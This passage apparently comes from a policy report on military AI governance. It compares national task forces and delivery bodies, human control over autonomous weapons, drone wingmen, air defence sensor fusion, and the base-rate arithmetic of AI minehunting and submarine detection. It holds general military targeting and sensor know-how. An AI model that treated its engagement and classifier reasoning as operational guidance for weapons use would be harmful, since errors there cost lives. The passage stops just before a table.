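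The commissioners recommended that the United States publicly declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. They also wanted talks with both countries about how AI could destabilise a crisis. In a footnote, they accepted the use of AI in early warning, where it could compare data from several sensors and catch false alarms.

They admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but argued that the pledges would help anyway, because countries would have less reason to automate their nuclear command if they were confident that others were not doing so. They called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it is probably an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, so an unverifiable promise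 would change nothing.

An assurance game fits nuclear launch fairly well, because no government gains from a machine starting a nuclear war by mistake. It fits conventional weapons less well, because a side that secretly kept autonomous weapons might win battles with them. This difference could explain why the commission wanted pledges from Russia and China on nuclear launch, even though they couldn't be verified, but dismissed such pledges on autonomous weapons. However, the commissioners also noted that leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order might automate launch whatever other countries promise.

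### The French task force

Florence Parly, France's armed forces minister, set out her AI priorities in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, in April 2019. She assigned a dedicated team to write a full report, which it finished that September. The ministry released a public version in December, according to the summary *Report of the AI Task Force by the French Armed Forces Ministry*.

The team's theme was "controlled" defence AI, and its work included a roadmap for an ethical and legal framework. It also argued for speed. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the team's warning that France would miss a technological turning point and lose its operational advantage if it failed to adopt AI. The study says France has publicly justified military AI by its value in battle, the protection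 of French troops and compliance with humanitarian law.

In the Saclay speech, Parly said France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control. This limit is firmer than the American commission's position, but it rules out only machines that are entirely outside human control. The jammed drone might still be acceptable, depending on how much control the ministry thinks is enough.

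France did not create a permanent agency until 2024. The next armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, presented a strategy to speed up defence AI on 8 March that year, and the ministry created its AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) gives the agency's purpose as guaranteeing the ministry's sovereign control over the technology. AMIAD has since worked on AI for jamming systems and on a supercomputer. The French company Mistral AI supplies models under AMIAD's oversight, beginning with areas such as maritime surveillance. France has said it plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030.

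### From Task Force Lima to the AI Futures Steering Committee

The commission and the French task force both finished before generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, came into wide use. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima in 2023 to examine the technology's possible uses and risks. According to the news site DefenseScoop, it wound Lima down in 2024 and began an effort to deliver generative AI faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models.

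Congress still wanted another study, this one of AI that did not yet exist. Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses IBM's definition of AGI as a system able to match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task.

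The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), makes the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. They have to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist
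- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess what adversaries may do with advanced AI, and propose defences
- analyse how such systems would affect future commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing them, including ethical and technical limits.

The strategy must cover how people could override an AI system. It must also keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical", which gives the committee considerable discretion.

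The secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the public will get the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and no news of a meeting had emerged by early December. The committee may be working without public notice, since the law does not require the Pentagon to announce its creation or its meetings. But Basumallik and colleagues note that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that busy members will send subordinates, who would write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary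 in March to stress the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

AI companies release more capable models several times a year, so a system that counts as "more advanced than any existing" one at the committee's first meeting could be in military use before the committee reports. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force should finish its 120-day study at about the same time as the committee. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Two groups of senior officials will therefore be advising on overlapping questions early in 2027.

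### The delivery bodies of 2026

Britain's RAID has the most authority of the new delivery bodies because of its direct line to the defence chief and its exemptions. On 10 June 2026, the defence secretary, John Healey, and four other defence leaders assigned it four areas of work in a letter to staff, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026).

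RAID's first jobs are in intelligence and planning. It must also help forces understand radio and radar signals where an enemy is jamming them, and field swarms, which are groups of uncrewed vehicles that AI helps to coordinate. Swarms are the hardest of these four areas to keep under human control because one operator cannot closely watch every vehicle. In the same letter, the leaders listed developing the ministry's "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI" as a future action. The ministry already had rules on AI, but RAID started work before this framework was ready.

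The GenAI.mil Task Force, with its two captains, is at the other end of the scale. Its experts have helped units such as the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps streamline their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The Pentagon announced the 180-day pilot in late May, so it should have ended around mid-November. Much of the work is adapting existing models to a unit's routine, but the Pentagon's AI office also wants the experts to support battlefield decisions.

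Task Force Talon Synapse brings together about 20 American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity in Abu Dhabi. When Stassis reported the plan in July, the launch was due within weeks. The team will apply AI to intelligence support, the protection of critical infrastructure and the monitoring of regional security. Central Command calls it the first task force of its kind between two countries. If a shared tool wrongly identifies a boat as a threat and one partner attacks it, it may be unclear who is responsible, because both countries may have supplied the data and the software. The announcement described the team's tasks and staffing but not how the partners would divide responsibility.

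Ukraine's A1 is a permanent centre, but its job is also to deliver AI tools. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, plans to follow it with separate centres for drones, artillery and strikes at different ranges, according to *Defense Ministry launches Defense AI Center "A1"*. Each will study the battlefield continuously and decide what to develop next. Unlike developers in the other countries, Ukraine's can soon check a forecast of enemy action against what the enemy did. They also have less time for review, because soldiers may die if a tool arrives late.

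In the 2025 defence law, Congress ordered another delivery task force, this one to build AI "sandboxes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Sandboxes are isolated computing environments where staff can experiment without affecting live systems.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Type | Members | Domains | Length | Public report | Human control |
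|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI task force | Study | Government, services, industry, universities | Aviation, naval, land, cyber, nuclear, biological | February to June 2018 | Official summaries only | Safety was in its terms; advice undisclosed |
| US commission (NSCAI) | Study | 15 commissioners, including technology executives | Warfare, intelligence, cyber, biosecurity, economy | 2018 to 2021 | Yes, March 2021 | A human authorises weapons; only humans authorise nuclear use |
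| French AI task force | Study | Dedicated team for the armed forces minister | Defence AI in general | April to September 2019 | Yes, December 2019 | "Controlled" AI within a legal and ethical framework |
| Task Force Lima | Study, leading to delivery | Pentagon staff | Generative AI | 2023 to 2024 | No full report known | Responsible use of generative AI |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Study | Senior Pentagon officials and officers | Advanced AI and AGI | Until December 2027 | Due 31 January 2027 | Must propose limits and study human override |
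| RAID | Delivery | Military and technical experts, with industry partners | Intelligence, jamming, planning, swarms | From June 2026, no end date announced | None announced | Ethics advisers; new framework in preparation |
| GenAI.mil Task Force | Delivery | Two captains and technical experts | Generative AI in operational units | 180 days from May 2026 | None announced | No separate rule announced |
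| Talon Synapse | Delivery | About 20 US and Emirati staff | Intelligence, infrastructure, regional monitoring | Announced July 2026, no end date | None announced | No shared rule announced |
| Ukraine's A1 | Permanent centre | Specialists recruited by the ministry | Battlefield data, forecasting, autonomy, command | Permanent | None announced | No separate rule announced |

The study bodies devote much more of their work to human control than the delivery bodies do. Soldiers using a delivery body's tools are still bound by their country's general law and policy. But a two-captain team is unlikely to reconsider those rules, even though its experts may be the first to see where a tool fails.

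These bodies pay little attention to some domains, including space. India put its space agency on the task force but left space out of the list of domains, and the American commission gave it no chapter. The steering committee includes the deputy head of the US Space Force, though its duties do not mention space. The omission is odd because space weapons could leave people very little time to decide. Michael told senators that the planned Golden Dome missile shield "has an autonomous element to it", and that an interceptor in orbit might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. In that time an officer would have to see the warning, judge whether it was real and approve the shot.

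Biological uses appear in India's terms of reference and in the American commission's call for biosecurity, but not in the announced tasks of any delivery body. One reason may be that ministries see biology as a matter for health agencies. Delivery teams also favour problems where a unit can use the result within months, so an outbreak-detection system is a poor fit if its first real test is years away.

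Nuclear command is missing for a different reason, because governments handle it in secret and few would give it to a fast-moving team. Madelaine McTernan, Britain's Chief of Defence Nuclear, signed the letter of June 2026, but the closest its list of actions comes to nuclear command is an assessment of how AI changes deterrence. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, runs a project on AI in nuclear command. Its executive committee includes people from industry, the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces. The project can inform officials but has no authority over what they build.

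### Were the reviews too slow?

Supporters of delivery bodies argue that armed forces already know AI is important and lose time by studying it again. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that American models lead open Chinese ones by a few months, while armed forces need years to turn a model into an advantage in battle. If so, adopting AI quickly matters more than having the best model. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that a three-month gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to work.

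The record supports them on the delays. The American commission wanted the foundations for widespread AI in place by 2025, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department were using AI before GenAI.mil launched in December 2025. By September 2026 he put the platform's users at up to two million a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. France took more than four and a half years to go from a task force report to a permanent AI agency.

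The Indian and French teams each finished their studies in about five months. Most of the delay came afterwards, when ministries had to find money, clean up data and create offices, so skipping the studies would have saved little time. Advice that cost almost nothing to follow was adopted more readily. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, much as the commission had recommended.

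Stanley's figures also call for caution because he runs the office that offers the platform. The Pentagon mandated its use, so having two million weekly users does not mean that they all find it valuable. An officer who shortens an email counts the same as an analyst who finds a hidden missile launcher. Commercial models had also improved greatly since 2021, which would have raised the number of users under almost any policy. The figures do show that the Pentagon can distribute AI quickly, but a better test of the platform's value would be whether units make fewer mistakes or finish important work sooner.

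### Does urgency displace scrutiny?

Critics worry that organisations under pressure to deliver will neglect the people who check their work. Some of that pressure is explicit. Air University reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, included testing and evaluation in a list of barriers his department would be "blowing up", and set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" with power to waive some requirements. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

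The best evidence for the critics comes from an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises the main findings. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten positions. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter.

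The dates complicate the critics' case, though. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's memo, and officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and help with government-wide resources on AI risk. Some of that work is also oversight. The division was already struggling before the push for speed, but the push made its weakness more serious, because three employees have far more to keep up with when many more people use AI.

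Congress has been slow as well. The law that created the steering committee also requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, but gives it until June 2027 to do so and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then GenAI.mil will have been running for two years. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), the Center for American Progress called on Congress to write stronger safeguards into the next defence law. A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting about large AI contractors and voluntary guidance for them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

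Fast delivery can improve scrutiny in one respect, because real use exposes faults that a committee would not think of. An expert working with an airborne unit might discover that a model invents grid references when a map is unclear. This helps only if someone records the fault and passes it on. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) recommended that federal agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The lessons from a 180-day pilot with no announced public report could easily be lost when its members return to their old jobs.

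### Advisers who also sell

The American commission is the clearest case of a possible conflict of interest. The Chattanooga Times Free Press reported that executives from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon sat on it while they worked for those companies. On the day the commission published its final report, Schmidt said that winning in AI would take "more money, more talent, stronger leadership". Some of that money would go to companies like the ones those executives worked for. The commission had recommended shared digital infrastructure, a large part of which is cloud computing, and in December 2022 the Pentagon picked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

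This does not prove that the executives steered the advice, because the four companies were the obvious American suppliers and would probably have won the contract anyway. Self-interest also doesn't explain the whole report, since the commission recommended AI weapons even though Google had shied away from them on ethical grounds. A conflict of interest is more plausible in the advice on infrastructure and spending than in the advice on a weapons ban, because none of the four was mainly an arms maker. But a panel with several cloud-computing executives is also less likely to ask whether the Pentagon should buy less cloud computing, and outsiders cannot measure the questions its members didn't raise.

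India accepted a similar conflict of interest when it chose the head of Tata Sons as chairman, and its ministry's secrecy makes the effect harder to judge. Readers of the American report can compare each recommendation with the list of commissioners. The steering committee avoids most of the problem by drawing almost all of its members from the Pentagon. However, it has to forecast the progress of models that private companies build, so it will depend on those companies for much of its information.

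In delivery bodies, companies are partners as well as advisers. According to the UK government, one of RAID's first partners is Rowden, a British engineering company that had recently received £25 million from the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor. The British state is both Rowden's investor and its customer, and a company that works alongside officers can influence what they decide they need. The government has good reason to support a domestic supplier, and officers need engineers who understand their problems. The announcement did not specify whether RAID can skip competitive tendering along with other controls, and the seriousness of the conflict of interest depends largely on that.

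## What does AI do in the air and at sea?

India's ministry has kept its task force's advice on aviation and naval warfare secret, but the equipment is easier to study. In 2026 two types of uncrewed American jet fired their first missiles, and US Navy robots searched the floor of the Strait of Hormuz for Iranian mines. Any general rule on human approval has to work both for a fighter pilot, who may have seconds to approve a drone's shot, and for a diver, who can often come back to a mine the next day.

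### A drone that takes orders from a fighter pilot

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a jet-powered drone that flies with a crewed fighter and takes orders from a person, usually the fighter's pilot. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance among the drone's possible missions. Each drone should cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, so the US Air Force could buy more of them and accept losing some. The Air Force has chosen two designs, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril.

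*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an October test in which an F-22 pilot gave a Fury drone high-level orders instead of steering it. Software on the drone interpreted the orders and carried them out, flying manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. Such an order might be to search the sky to the north, leaving the software to work out the route, speed and turns. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, tasks or software, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how hard the test was.

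The person giving the orders can also be on the ground. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that in February 2026 an operator at a ground console sent mission-level commands to a Vengeance during a flight of more than four hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes a trial in May in which a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to order manoeuvres and change the coordinates of an older drone, the Avenger, used as a stand-in.

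*Cockpit or Command Center*, a 2024 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares having a pilot control drones with having a command centre control them. A pilot can react faster to a sudden threat, while a command centre sees more of the campaign. If enemy fighters headed for a refuelling tanker hundreds of miles from a group of F-35s and their drones, a command centre could send the drones to protect the tanker and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. CSIS would choose between the two according to the mission. The choice also affects reliability, because a distant headquarters needs longer connections, which give an enemy more places to interfere.

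The U.S. Air Force has a stricter rule for weapons. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, issued after the Fury's first missile shot in July, promises that a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the drone can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". UK Defence Journal explains that a person sets the limits and authorises the attack, and the aircraft then performs parts of the sequence by itself.

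Those parameters determine how much the pilot decides, and the Air Force has not published them. For example, a pilot might pick out one enemy fighter and allow the drone to shoot it within the next minute if it comes closer than 40 kilometres. The drone would choose its approach and when to launch, but the Pentagon would class it as a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target. If the pilot allowed the drone to shoot any hostile fighter in a certain block of sky, the software would select the target, and the Pentagon would class the same drone as an autonomous weapon.

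Pilots may also come to approve shots on less information. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters, said that pilots new to the drones wanted to see and control everything, but as they grew comfortable their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that" (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). It is sensible for pilots to stop checking fuel levels and routes, since nobody can fly three aircraft at once, but it would be a mistake to stop checking the evidence that a distant aircraft is hostile.

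### When the link fails

An enemy can jam the connection between pilot and drone, and distance or terrain can break it. The drone could then fly home, circle until the connection returns, carry on with its mission without firing, or complete an attack that the pilot has already authorised. In its July announcement, the Air Force promises that the operator keeps command "at all times", but does not say what the drone does if the connection is lost.

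If the Air Force keeps its promise literally, a drone without a link cannot fire. It is harder to decide whether the drone should fire if the pilot authorised the shot ten seconds before the jamming began. The original 2012 text of Directive 3000.09 would have allowed the shot, because it barred a weapon that had lost contact only from attacking targets that no person had selected. But a pilot who realised a moment later that the target was a friendly aircraft would have no way to cancel.

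The promise also goes further than American policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the policy requires human judgment over the use of force but not a human in the loop. The Air Force could therefore seek approval for a more autonomous version without a change to the directive. It would have a strong reason to do so in a war against an opponent who is good at jamming, since its drones would otherwise be unable to fire where it needed them most.

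### What the flight tests have established

On 16 June 2026 the Air Force chose both designs for production and gave software contracts to Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, which will compete in two six-month phases. In July, crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada practised refuelling, loading and relaunching Furies as they would at a small forward base, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The Vengeance fired its first missile in November, from an internal bay that helps hide the aircraft from radar. Both types should fly in the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

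Both missiles flew at targets that existed only as data. The shots showed that each drone can carry a missile, receive a person's command and release the weapon safely, but it is still unknown whether either could find a real enemy that was turning hard and jamming the drone's sensors.

*Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (Indian Defense News, 2026) says the Air Force plans to buy more than 150 of these drones by the end of the decade. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) gives a goal of at least 500 by 2032, and the Air Force eventually wants 1,000. For fiscal year 2027, it requested $1.4 billion to develop the drones and $1.1 billion to buy them. In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would cut the development request by nearly $137 million, or about a tenth, MeriTalk reported.

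Much of the research on autonomous air combat predates these drones. In 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, where an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. In 2023, AI agents flew it, with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16.

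Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers argued in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025) that the simulated victory was less impressive than it looked, because the AI agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, speed and direction, while the human pilot did not. In real combat, a pilot's displays may show friendly aircraft as enemies, or show aircraft that are not there. An experienced pilot can notice when the displays make no sense and look for more information.

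An April 2026 test answered part of this objection. The X-62A carried a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft, and an AI agent used the pod's live data to fly towards a T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had used simulated target data. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod. Kohler reported in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that, in parallel trials, the team tested software rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set.

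Finding one training jet over a test range is still far easier than telling friends from enemies among decoys. Browne and colleagues also argue that software does badly in situations missing from its training data, and that no air force can collect data on an enemy's wartime tactics before the war. They compare this with the troubles of self-driving cars, a comparison that is weaker now that Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The argument about data still holds, because an enemy air force would invent new manoeuvres to make a CCA crash, whereas other drivers don't do that to a Waymo.

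Supporters of the CCA have a reply that relies on numbers rather than clever software. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force chief of staff, argued in 2023 that large numbers of drones would give an enemy many more targets and perhaps lead it to waste missiles on them. Browne and colleagues doubt that extra aircraft help much if they cannot work out what is around them. They are probably right about aircraft that have to shoot, but a decoy can draw fire without understanding the battle, and it needs no authority to use a weapon.

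### From radar track to gunfire

India's army directs its air defence guns and missiles with Akashteer, a system made by Bharat Electronics, whose head sat on the 2018 task force. The defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, quoted by Indian Defense News, said Akashteer works with the air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System, which connects radars, aircraft and air defence weapons in one network.

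Systems of this type generally work in five steps:

1. Tracking: each radar records an object's position again and again, and software joins the positions into a track with a speed and direction.
2. Fusion: software works out which tracks from different radars belong to the same object, then combines them.
3. Identification: it compares the object with flight plans and with the coded signals that friendly aircraft send.
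4. Threat ranking: it orders the hostile objects by how soon they will arrive and what they could hit.
5. Engagement: it proposes a gun or missile for each threat. A person approves the shot or, in an automatic mode, watches and can stop it.

Fusion gives more weight to the better sensor. Suppose one radar puts a drone 10,000 metres from an air base, with a typical error of 100 metres, and another puts it at 10,100 metres, with a typical error of 50. The standard method weights each measurement by one over the square of its error, so the second radar counts four times as much:

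(1 × 10,000 + 4 × 10,100) ÷ 5 = 10,080 metres

The combined estimate has a typical error of about 45 metres, slightly better than either radar alone.

The ranking depends more on arrival time than on distance. A drone 10 kilometres away that flies at 50 metres per second will arrive in 200 seconds. A missile 50 kilometres away that flies at 1,000 metres per second will arrive in 50 seconds, so it ranks first even though it is five times as far away.

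None of this arithmetic needs machine learning. AI is more useful for identification. For example, it can learn to tell a small drone from a large bird by how the radar echo flickers. *Battlefield of the future*, an article about AI by Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi, describes Akashteer as "automated", but a system can be automated without learning from data.

### Akashteer in May 2025

India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting says Akashteer intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile on 9 and 10 May 2025, during the conflict with Pakistan. Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi, who work in KPMG India's defence practice, repeat the claim, but they cite the ministry's press release, so their article adds no independent evidence.

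The word "every" is hard to accept, because Indian officers acknowledged limited damage at several air force stations at a briefing on 10 May. Akashteer may have dealt with everything in the sectors it covered, but no independent count of what Pakistan fired and what got through has come to light. Media reports that Pakistan hit Indian fighter jets are a separate matter, because Akashteer directs defences on the ground. The air force has neither confirmed nor denied those losses, according to Bhattacharjya.

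A perfect score, even if it were true, would not show how often the system tracked something that was not there, how much ammunition the gunners used, or whether an officer approved each shot. Those details would be more useful than the score to anyone deciding how far to automate the next version.

### Cheap drones and expensive missiles

Singh said an interceptor missile may cost Rs 5–10 crore (about $600,000 to $1.2 million), which makes it an inefficient weapon against cheap drones. If an attacker sent 100 drones that cost Rs 20 lakh (about $24,000) each, the raid would cost Rs 20 crore. Firing one missile at each drone would cost the defender Rs 500–1,000 crore, 25 to 50 times as much. That is also more than the Rs 400 crore a year that India's 2019 order set aside for all defence AI.

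This is why older anti-aircraft guns have become useful again. India has upgraded its guns with modern radar and network connections, and their shells cost far less than missiles. But guns have a short range. If a gun can reach three kilometres, its crew has 60 seconds to hit a drone flying straight towards it at 50 metres per second, and several drones may come at once. Someone also has to decide which drones to leave to the guns and which few to target with missiles. Software can update those decisions every second as drones fall or change course, but officers talking over a radio cannot. Relying on guns therefore costs less but depends more on automation.

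The cost comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because a defender should weigh the price of the missile against the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A missile that costs Rs 10 crore is worth firing if it saves a radar worth Rs 200 crore. The greater danger is running out of missiles. A battery that has fired all its missiles at cheap drones has none left for the ballistic missile that follows, and replacements take time even when there is money to buy them.

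### How navies look for mines

A sea mine can lie on the seabed for weeks before a ship sets it off. US intelligence officials believe Iran laid Maham 3 mines, which use magnetic sensors to detect passing ships, according to The National's *UK navy seeks civilian ships to carry Hormuz minehunter drones* (2026). Such a mine is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's reasoning about landmines.

Navies divide the hunt into four steps:

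1. Detect: sonar sends out pulses of sound, and an object on the seabed returns a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it.
2. Classify: an operator or a program judges from the size, shape and shadow whether the object looks like a mine.
3. Identify: a diver or a camera gets close enough to establish what it is.
4. Neutralise: a diver or a robot places an explosive charge beside the mine and destroys it.

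In minehunting, AI is most useful for classification, which means looking through thousands of similar pictures. Uncrewed vessels help with the other steps by keeping sailors out of the minefield. Britain planned to send an autonomous boat called Harrier and a torpedo-shaped underwater craft, the Iver4, which can search down to 100 metres. Both need a larger ship to carry them, so the Royal Navy looked for civilian vessels to charter.

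Underwater craft need to be able to work without a connection more than a CCA does, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and sound carries data too slowly for live sonar pictures. Navies plan for them to be normally out of contact, so the craft have to steer and search by themselves, then deliver their pictures when they surface or return to the ship.

### A thousand objects and ten mines

Suppose a survey finds 1,000 objects on the seabed and 10 of them are mines. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the mines and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless objects. On average it will flag:

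- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 mines
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 harmless objects

That makes 59 flagged objects, of which only 16 per cent are mines. Most alarms are false, even though the classifier is right about 95 per cent of the time, because there are 99 harmless objects for every mine.

If each inspection takes an hour, the software cuts the work of the person checking the alarms from 1,000 hours to 59. But most of those 59 hours go on rocks, tyres and oil drums, and after five false alarms in a row the checker may dismiss a real mine. This is the opposite of the risk in the earlier armed drone example, where the operator was too ready to approve because the software had been right ninety times in a row.

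Missed mines are a bigger worry for ships. If the classifier's errors are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of catching all ten mines, and about a 40 per cent chance of leaving at least one among the 941 objects that nobody inspects.

The navy can make the classifier more cautious by lowering its threshold. Suppose the classifier then catches 99 per cent of the mines but flags 20 per cent of the harmless objects. The chance of missing at least one mine falls to about 10 per cent, while the number of objects to inspect rises from 59 to about 208. A commander should decide how much risk to accept for how many hours of diving before the survey starts, and not leave that decision to the company that supplied the software.

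Real seabeds are harder to search than this. gCaptain's *Clearing the Strait* (2026), a sponsored article, describes debris on the floor of the Strait of Hormuz that can mask mines. A sponsor that sells mine-hunting equipment has an interest in making the job sound difficult, but debris would plausibly increase both the false alarms and the misses.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran said it had laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz. In April, US officials estimated that clearing the channel could take six months after the war ended (Shehadi and Harding, 2026, *Small boat fleets ready to overcome mine threats in Strait of Hormuz*).

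*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) summarises a Financial Times account of a covert four-month US Navy operation in the strait, carried out mostly at night. Uncrewed boats and underwater craft searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspicious object, divers could approach it from inflatable boats and attach a charge, or a robotic craft could destroy it. *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a British force also reached the region in June, with a remotely operated vehicle that can locate, identify and destroy mines.

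So robots did much of the searching, but it is not public how much of the classification was done by AI. The Cipher Brief reported that when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called in May for new rules on autonomous weapons, one of his reasons was that the United States wanted "autonomous mine-seeking capabilities" for the strait. This suggests the equipment then in use needed more human help than he would like.

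By September, shipping executives and security advisers were confident that the southern part of the strait, near Oman, was clear of mines, but they were less sure about the rest. The International Maritime Organization had said in June that about 80 mines were in the main shipping lanes, but the only confirmed sighting in the Financial Times account came from a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Iran claimed on 31 August that a supertanker had struck two mines, although maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes during the conflict.

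This uncertainty is hard to remove partly because the classifier makes mistakes. If a survey of 1,000 objects contained no mines, the classifier would still flag about 50, so a long list of suspicious objects is poor evidence that anyone laid mines. The classifier also misses some mines, so a clean result does not prove that the lane is safe. Insurers charge more because of this uncertainty, and cover for a typical supertanker can cost up to ten times its prewar level, or about $10 million.

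A cleared lane can also become dangerous again overnight. On 30 August American forces struck Iranian launchers that, according to the US military, were about to fire mines into the strait. If mines can be laid that quickly, regular surveys would matter more than one thorough search. Software suits this work because it can compare tonight's sonar images with last week's and flag only new objects.

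### Listening for submarines

Submarines try not to make recognisable sounds. Navies listen for them with passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones called hydrophones and sends out no pulses. Software separates the sound into frequencies. A seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a beat 14 times a second, and pumps and generators add steady tones. An analyst, or a classifier trained on recordings, can compare the pattern with a library of known vessels.

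AI can monitor many hydrophones at once without getting tired. According to a photo caption in Bhattacharjya's article, India's defence ministry has an underwater surveillance device that uses AI or machine learning to go through large volumes of data. The caption has no information on how well the device works.

The training data problem applies here too. A navy can record its own submarines at any time but rarely gets good recordings of an opponent's newest boats. Sound also travels differently as the water's temperature and saltiness change, and a captain can make a submarine quieter by slowing down.

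False alarms are a bigger problem in submarine detection than in mine hunting because submarines pass rarely. If a system judges 1,000 sound samples a day and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it will produce 10 false alarms a day. If a foreign submarine passes once every 100 days, the crew will investigate about 1,000 false alarms for each submarine. Navies can reduce the number by requiring matching detections from several hydrophones or by waiting to see whether the sound persists, since a slow-moving submarine will usually still be nearby an hour later.

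In peacetime, crews usually respond to a detection by following the submarine, so a wrong classification mostly wastes fuel and flying hours. In wartime, it could lead a crew to attack a neutral or friendly submarine. Better detection would also affect nuclear deterrence, because several countries hide some of their nuclear weapons on submarines.

### One approval rule in four situations

Suppose a government required a person to approve every use of a weapon. The table shows how this rule would work in each of the four uses. The times are rough.

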